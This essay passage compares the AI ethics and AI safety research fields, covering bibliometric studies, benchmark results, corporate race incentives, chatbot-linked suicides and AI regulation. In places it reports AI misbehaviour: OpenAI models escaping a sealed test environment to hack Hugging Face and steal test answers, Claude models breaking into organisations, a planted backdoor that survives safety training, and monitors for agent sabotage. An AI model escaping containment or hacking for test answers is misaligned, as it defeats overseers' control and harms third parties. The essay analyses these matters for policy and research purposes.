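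This success depended on knowing what to look for. Race and gender are familiar categories, and anyone can check the repair by changing only the name on an application. No one has a similar set of verified examples of a superhuman model deceiving people. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in open models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. General safety training, which didn't use the trigger, left it in place at four of the five sizes. That is close to Christiano's worry, although a planted backdoor is much simpler than a plan a model has formed itself.

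### What the two literatures share

Methods might transfer well even if researchers rarely exchange them. To measure contact between the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from before July 2025, with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from laboratory websites, individual researchers' pages and an existing collection of safety papers. A language model scored each paper for engagement with the other field and for integration of both fields' concerns, and these scores placed it in one of the four modes.

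By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 were examples of coexistence, 59 of critical bridging and 32 of confrontation. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers contained no reference to the other field.

Yet researchers in both fields often study the same things. Both want to understand how models reach their outputs. Ethics scholars mostly want to explain decisions to the people affected, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Both complain that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, don't measure what developers claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the overlap in learning human values most striking. Safety researchers have developed ways to train models on people's preferences, and ethics scholars have studied how to find out what different groups of people value.

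Values are also the main subject of the bridging papers. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning and 25% with learning a reward from human judgements, compared with about 10% each among disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or somebody is trying to trick it. At the disengaged papers' rate of 20.19%, about 12 of them would have. This is odd, because robustness is one of Casper's best examples of a method that everybody needs. Researchers who write about both fields seem to prefer discussing what AI should value to developing methods that both fields could use.

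The 95.4% needs careful reading, however, because the scores record only whether a paper discusses the other field. A researcher who borrowed an interpretability tool to reduce bias without discussing the field it came from would count as disengaged, so the study probably misses some of the transfer that Casper expected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", where the two fields would naturally meet.

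The scoring also had weaknesses. When the researchers scored some papers themselves, they at first agreed only modestly with the model, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the rarer modes, but only 100 of the thousands it had labeled disengaged. If 2% of all the papers labeled disengaged were mislabeled, the model missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found.

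Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics research. From 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and then a language model to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

But 51% of these repeat authors count as "mixed", which is hard to reconcile with so deep a divide. Safety authors stayed within their camp in 73.5% of their collaborations and ethics authors in 68.2%. For every link between the camps, there were therefore about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. That makes 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, which leaves no links for mixed authors. The headline figure therefore appears to cover only the half of repeat authors who are not mixed. Random pairing among these would have kept about half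 of all links within a camp, so the separation is real, but it doesn't describe the whole community. The "mixed" label is generous, though, because one keyword from the other list in one paper is enough to earn it.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, they give a similar figure for authors. The best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, as in most sciences. Their better evidence of a divide between the fields is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5%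 when the labels are random.

### What improves without special effort

Tractability also depends on what would happen if nobody worked on a problem. If a harm shrinks whenever developers build a more capable model, research aimed at it adds little. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on tests such as mathematics and reading, and measured how closely each safety score followed it. In this selection of their results, a positive figure means more capable models tended to be safer.

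| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | +82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | +81% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | +33% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −37% |
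| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested mostly tracked models' general capability. Scores on the main bias and jailbreak tests did not, and more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for weapons. So the problems that developers can expect to shrink without deliberate work are not confined to one research community. Bias, which AI ethics researchers study, and resistance to misuse, which concerns catastrophic-risk researchers, both need that work. Models' knowledge of what is right also improved much more reliably than their behavior.

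A developer can still make bias seem to shrink by choosing a test on which more capable models tend to score better. On a version of BBQ in which each question contains enough information to answer it, scores have a 77% correlation with capability. That version was meant only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind and others for reporting it as a measure of safety.

Those models are old now, but newer studies also find that capability alone doesn't bring safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour in models that act as agents. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots. As the models grew, their awareness of danger improved at about one-sixth the rate of their planning ability. Larger models looked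 safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

Models that do better on one agent test can even do worse on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with higher scores on knowledge tests completed more customer-service tasks but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. It also showed that a single safety score may mean little. On one benchmark, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models, although it can't tell a safe action from an unsafe one. This resembles the problem with COMPAS, in that a program can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another.

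The effect of size on sycophancy also depends on how developers train their models, so larger models are not always more sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models. In generation 2.5, Pro was clearly more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better). In generation 3.0, it was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53).

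Canale asks how much work it takes to keep a harm below a fixed level as models grow, a more useful question than whether a score rises. If that work grows more slowly than the model, scaling helps. From public data on text classifiers, Canale estimates that a model ten times larger needs about four times as much computing to be equally resistant to attack. In a pilot on open language models, correcting false answers took no more work as size increased. Reducing sycophancy took an estimated nearly eight times the work for a model ten times larger, but that estimate is too uncertain to show whether scaling helps. These are small experiments by one person, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about the leading systems. The work also rose faster among the larger models, so results from small ones may be too optimistic.

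### When safeguards conflict

Methods from one field can also cause harm in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 warning by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. A filter that learns to treat certain words as abuse may also block people who use those words about themselves, or who write in a dialect that the people labelling the examples didn't know. Even if the filter makes the model less offensive on average, the model may become less useful to some of the people the filter was supposed to protect.

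Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a mathematical proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They want researchers to study systematically how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when those safeguards conflict. Hardly anyone is now in a position to do this, since none of the bridging papers deals with robustness.

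Chouldechova's equation also applies to a monitor that watches for dangerous behaviour, because the monitor sorts cases into two groups as COMPAS does. Suppose an AI company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are sabotage. A monitor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 111 for every act of sabotage it catches, so the staff who check the alarms may soon stop paying attention. The company can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss more sabotage.

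If the monitor watches customers instead, fairness becomes a problem too. Suppose that attempts to misuse a model are rare everywhere but twice as common among users in one country as in another. If the same share of the monitor's flags are correct in both countries, and it misses the same share of real attempts in each, it will flag innocent users in the first country about twice as often. This could happen even if the company had no prejudice and didn't use nationality.

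Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. Researchers would then have to confront conflicts between the two goals instead of leaving them to whoever deploys the model. But the benchmark's designers would first have to choose a definition of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues' result means that they can't satisfy all three of its fairness conditions wherever misuse is more common in one group than another.

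## Whether corporate incentives and concentrated power unite the two

The organization that deploys a model, usually a company, decides how long to test it, which safeguards to pay for and how much to tell the public. A handful of companies make these decisions for most of the world's users. Many people in both fields blame those companies' incentives more than any technical fault. If they are right, a chatbot that harms children and an agent that escapes its operators' control could share a cause even if the technical failures were unrelated.

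### Why it pays to release early

A company that releases a product first wins customers, and if the product turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose two companies can each release a product now or test it for another six months. Customers will spend $100 million. If both companies release now, or both wait, they get $50 million each. If only one releases now, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million. Each untested product does $60 million of harm, and the courts make the company pay $6 million of that. The table gives one company's income after that payment.

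| | The rival tests | The rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests** | $50 million | $20 million |
| **The company releases now** | $74 million | $44 million |

Each company earns $24 million more by releasing now than by testing, whatever its rival does, so both release. Each ends up with $44 million instead of the $50 million it would have had if both had tested, and the public bears $108 million of harm.

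Early release is worth $30 million before any payment for harm, so both companies would test if the courts made each pay more than half of the $60 million. Lawsuits and fines can therefore work well against harms that a company can afford to pay for.

Liability laws work badly against catastrophes. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets would gain $30 million by releasing a system before its rivals, but releasing now carries a 1% chance of a disaster. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 million, whether the disaster costs $1 billion or kills a million people. The managers could die too, but a manager who expects a rival to release anyway may not believe that waiting makes anyone safer. Laws meant to prevent catastrophes have to act before release, for instance through inspections, because nobody could collect the full damages afterwards.

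*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that customers, researchers and governments are too dependent on AI companies to correct these incentives. A few firms own the data centres, employ much of the talent and control the routes to customers. Their laboratories have such a large presence at the main machine-learning conferences that they influence what academics study. Even the apparent challengers depend on bigger firms, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Governments learn about a new model largely from the company that built it.

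### The deaths of young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google and left in 2021 after Google declined to release it. They founded Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. Google's caution didn't keep such a product off the market, because the two engineers took the idea to a start-up with much less reputation to lose.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, alleging that the company had released a product it knew to be unsafe for children. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died in November 2023, sued later. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote, but in May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss Garcia's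 case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Google had meanwhile rehired both founders, in a 2024 deal that newspapers valued at $2.7 billion. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death. It is hard to establish how far a chatbot contributed to any one suicide, but the founders made their fortunes before a court had considered the question.

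In a similar case, Adam Raine, 16, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. His father told senators that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Woolf notes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that on the day the parents filed the suit, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two political funds that would oppose politicians sceptical of AI. The timing was presumably a coincidence, but the sum gives an idea of how much more influence over legislation the companies have than the families.

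### The race to automate AI research

Catastrophic-risk researchers apply the same argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company that automated its research first might gain a lead its rivals could never close, a far larger reward than a share of one market. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* summarises. They wrote that some companies may be close to automating AI research completely, and that competition makes it difficult for any company or country to slow down alone.

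Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety, according to PBS (2026). Anthropic's decisions in 2026 match what the table would predict. In February the company removed a core safety commitment, as Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reports, and so no longer promised to pause on its own. In June it called for an option to slow or pause development across the industry, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A company that expects its rivals to continue would refuse to stop alone but might welcome an agreement that stopped everyone. Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November, and McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*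 (2026) reports that critics think this will test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

Other people have already borne some of the harm. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. OpenAI then revealed that its models were responsible. Its staff had removed the models' safeguards and were testing their hacking skills in a sealed environment. The models broke out, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to one of the tests. OpenAI did not notice for several days. Anthropic checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting as early as April.

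The damage seems to have been limited, and nothing proves that haste caused the escapes. A company without rivals might also build a leaky test environment, but it could stop testing until it had fixed the leak, without fear of falling behind. The episode also shows how much outsiders depend on the companies for information. Hugging Face detected an attack, but the developers had to identify whose models were behind it, and Anthropic's incidents came to light only because Anthropic looked for them.

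### Blaming the same companies

Some effective altruists have concluded that the two fields face a common opponent. They argue that AI may be a clever mimic that its makers oversell, with talk of AGI shielding them from blame for the harm their unreliable products do. Or superintelligence may be close, in which case the research itself puts everyone's lives at risk. Either way, a few companies decide what to do without consulting anyone else, so people can try to restrain them without first settling which possibility is true. Researchers in both fields could press for slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny.

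They also expect each field to gain something. Catastrophic-risk researchers, many of whom have seen only a technical problem, would learn to see companies' power as a cause of danger. AI ethics scholars would gain urgency and a reason to act on research before it becomes a product. They cite the precedent of solar geoengineering, a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which a fairly small coalition has held back for years. The example is encouraging, but that coalition did not have to oppose companies earning billions of dollars from the technology.

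The AI Now Institute, which published *Artificial Power*, starts from AI ethics and reaches a similar position. It argues that the important question about ChatGPT is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether the product is useful. The institute says its case against the industry holds "whether or not the technology even works well". It traces the danger to the same firms and recommends strict bans on the most harmful uses, regulation at every stage from development to use, stronger unions and the break-up of the largest companies.

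The institute, however, regards talk of AGI as one of the companies' tools. It thinks the story of a single, inevitable and imminent future mainly helps those who claim to be building it. In an alliance, the institute would have to campaign beside people whose main reason for alarm is that story, while telling the public that the story is advertising.

Unaccountable power is a better candidate than profit for a common cause of the harms studied in AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers from both fields, inadequate governance was among the main concerns the fields shared. The writer Ted Chiang thinks fears of existential risk from AI are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism, according to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. That may describe many people's feelings, but capitalism doesn't explain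 all of the danger. The Soviet state had no shareholders, yet it ran the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and a government laboratory could lose control of an AI system too.

Competition and concentration are also separate causes, and reducing one can make the other worse. If the market in the table had a single seller, that seller would have no rival and so would gain nothing by releasing early. A regulator who split the seller in two would reduce its power but start a race. Limiting advanced AI to one or two carefully supervised developers would slow the race but leave those developers with extraordinary power. The AI Now Institute worries more about concentration, while the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worry more about the race.

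### Open models and licences

This tension is sharpest in the argument about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. Licensing, by contrast, would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. In practice, this would leave the most powerful models to a few large companies.

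AI ethics scholars have reason to fear licences. Schneier on Security's 2023 essay warns that the regulations Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta then favoured would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. A safety audit that costs $5 million takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Licences would also make it harder for independent researchers to examine a model, because its owner could decide who may inspect it. The essay proposes a publicly run AI project as a counterweight to the companies, but catastrophic-risk researchers might see that as one more competitor in the AI race.

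Catastrophic-risk researchers fear open weights mainly because nobody can take them back. The maker of a closed model can block a user or fix a weakness, but someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards and ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Defenders can use the same model, but the Center for AI Safety argues that attackers usually have the advantage. An open model might help develop a vaccine against an engineered disease, for example, but many people would die before it was ready. Open weights can worsen present harms as well, since a person who downloads an image generator can remove the filter that stops it from making sexual images of children.

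Companies have used both arguments. More than 50 of them signed a letter in July 2026 saying that open-weight models promote competition and spread the benefits of AI. Jensen Huang publicised it, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone who runs such models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the same month that it "seems dangerous" to hold that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. He may be right, but as the head of Meta he is an unlikely opponent of concentrated power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Supporters can see this as a company asking for limits on itself, while critics can see it as an established company asking for a barrier against newcomers.

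The conflict is narrower than the slogans suggest. Legislators can exempt small developers from audits, and the companies behind the July letter described an ecosystem of cheap, specialised open models alongside a small number of more powerful ones for the hardest problems. They didn't ask for every model to be open. The remaining dispute is over the most powerful models, and anyone who wants only a few developers to have them also needs a way of controlling those developers.

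The United States currently restricts access to some AI models but has no licensing system. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government restricted it. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the president's departing AI adviser, ruled out a formal licensing regime while the White House was using emergency powers to delay the most advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, objects that this lets the administration pick winners and losers on a whim. A licensing system with published criteria and a right of appeal would be more accountable, and it might suit both fields better than the current approach.

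### Races between states

Governments compete with each other, as companies do. A country that expects its rivals to automate AI research first has the same reason to hurry as a company does, and no court can make it pay for the harm. If the United States broke up or bankrupted every AI company within its borders, Chinese developers and the armed forces of several countries would keep developing AI.

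*Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Any agreement to slow down would need a way for countries to check each other's compliance. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

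AI Now Institute argues that the industry and its allies use the supposed arms race with China to win subsidies and tax exemptions and to avoid regulation. That is quite possibly true, but a race can be real and still be a convenient excuse. In the Cold War, arms manufacturers on both sides exaggerated the other side's strength, but both sides did have missiles.

The two fields' remedies differ more when states are racing than when companies are. A country can stop its own banks from using a biased mortgage program whatever other countries do, but protecting itself from a superintelligence built abroad would take a treaty and inspectors.

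### Where governments have drawn the border

Legislators and officials have mostly treated the two kinds of harm separately. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that these had always been the team's priorities and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), also described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the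 leading companies. An institute that relies on such partnerships can lose access by being too critical of the companies.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the agency's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory because AI Now considers the most advanced models insecure enough to threaten national security themselves.

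The line Kyle drew in Britain separates crime and security from fairness, rather than present harms from future ones, so it doesn't follow the border between the two communities. The institute took on a new team to study fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and its remit runs from today's criminals to AI that nobody directs. It leaves out the part of AI ethics that concerns discrimination and rights.

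The European Union made a similar but less sharp distinction. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks of the most capable models. The final version requires developers of those models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions discrimination only as an example of what companies should consider when they look for other systemic risks. The AI Act covers biased hiring and credit software separately, under its rules for high-risk uses.

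California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes a hiring program that wrongly rejects a million people and a chatbot that contributes to 40 suicides over a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar scope. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them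 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

These states also addressed the other harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots of the kind Character.AI offered. It requires companies to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. The legislature wrote separate laws for the two kinds of harm in the same session, but both laws use much the same method of making companies publish their precautions and report to the state. That suggests the two kinds of harm share a remedy for ignorance and secrecy, though the precautions themselves differ.

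### Who signs together

In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf describes the opposition as a rare alliance of left-wing Democrats such as Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child-protection law that she and her colleagues had just passed. Others wanted to keep states free to regulate the most powerful models. The ban threatened both, so its opponents could work together without agreeing on their reasons, as Stix and Maas recommend. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to one.

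Such an alliance is easiest when people only have to block something. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further. According to the Future of Life Institute, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The demand for public support is about legitimacy, which AI ethics scholars have long emphasised. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. But its long list of selected signatories doesn't include a prominent AI ethics scholar, so the coalition had widened more across politics than across the two research fields.

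A coalition against Anthropic in November 2026 did include people from AI ethics. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

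Nate Soares signed as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Émile Torres, who with Timnit Gebru had traced the ideas of Yudkowsky's circle to eugenics, also signed. Other signatories include Rumman Chowdhury, a leading figure in AI ethics, and Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represented Megan Garcia against Character.AI. Gebru, Bender and Buolamwini are not among the roughly 90 names displayed on the website. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that accelerationists signed too, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded their movement under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, admitted that the signatories "disagree on almost everything".

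They could agree because the statement names a culprit but doesn't propose a law. An accelerationist can read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint that Anthropic wants too much regulation, while Soares can read it as a complaint that the company wants too little. Critics also distrust Anthropic's reputation for opposite reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in an article on the institute's website that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current models. Hendrycks complains that the company is helping to bring a catastrophe about.

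The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. If the company closed, its competitors would still face the same incentives. Anthropic has said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

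The same article gives reasons why wider cooperation may be difficult. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a group that works on fairness and accountability, says the money behind the opposing camps has polarised the field. Politicians now either embrace AI safety or reject it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about superintelligence, thinks many people in AI safety are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt the companies. AI ethics scholars have made much the same criticism for years.

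### A company against a government

In February 2026, while negotiating over how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, quarrelled over two uses of AI that concern both fields. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful use except the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance is an old subject of AI ethics. Autonomous weapons worry AI ethics scholars because they may kill the wrong people, and catastrophic-risk researchers because people may not be able to stop them.

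Ford (2026), in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*, reports that officials threatened to use a Cold War law to make Anthropic comply. When it refused, Hegseth ordered his department to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages others from doing business with the company. Anthropic went to court, and judges have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

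The government wanted fewer limits and the company wanted to keep some, so the dispute doesn't fit the picture of reckless companies that governments must restrain. Anyone who proposes to take power away from AI companies has to ask who would get it, because nobody could have refused the Pentagon if it had owned the model.

Anthropic does not oppose military AI, however. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stresses that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its exception for surveillance protects only Americans. It is also uncomfortable for a private company to decide what an elected government may do, even if it decides well.

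In any case, the Pentagon can buy from other suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The index's expert reviewers called this shift an emerging risk of current harm, although the organisation that recruited them is best known for its warnings about extinction. Anthropic's terms protect nobody once the Pentagon buys from a competitor, but a law against both uses would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself.
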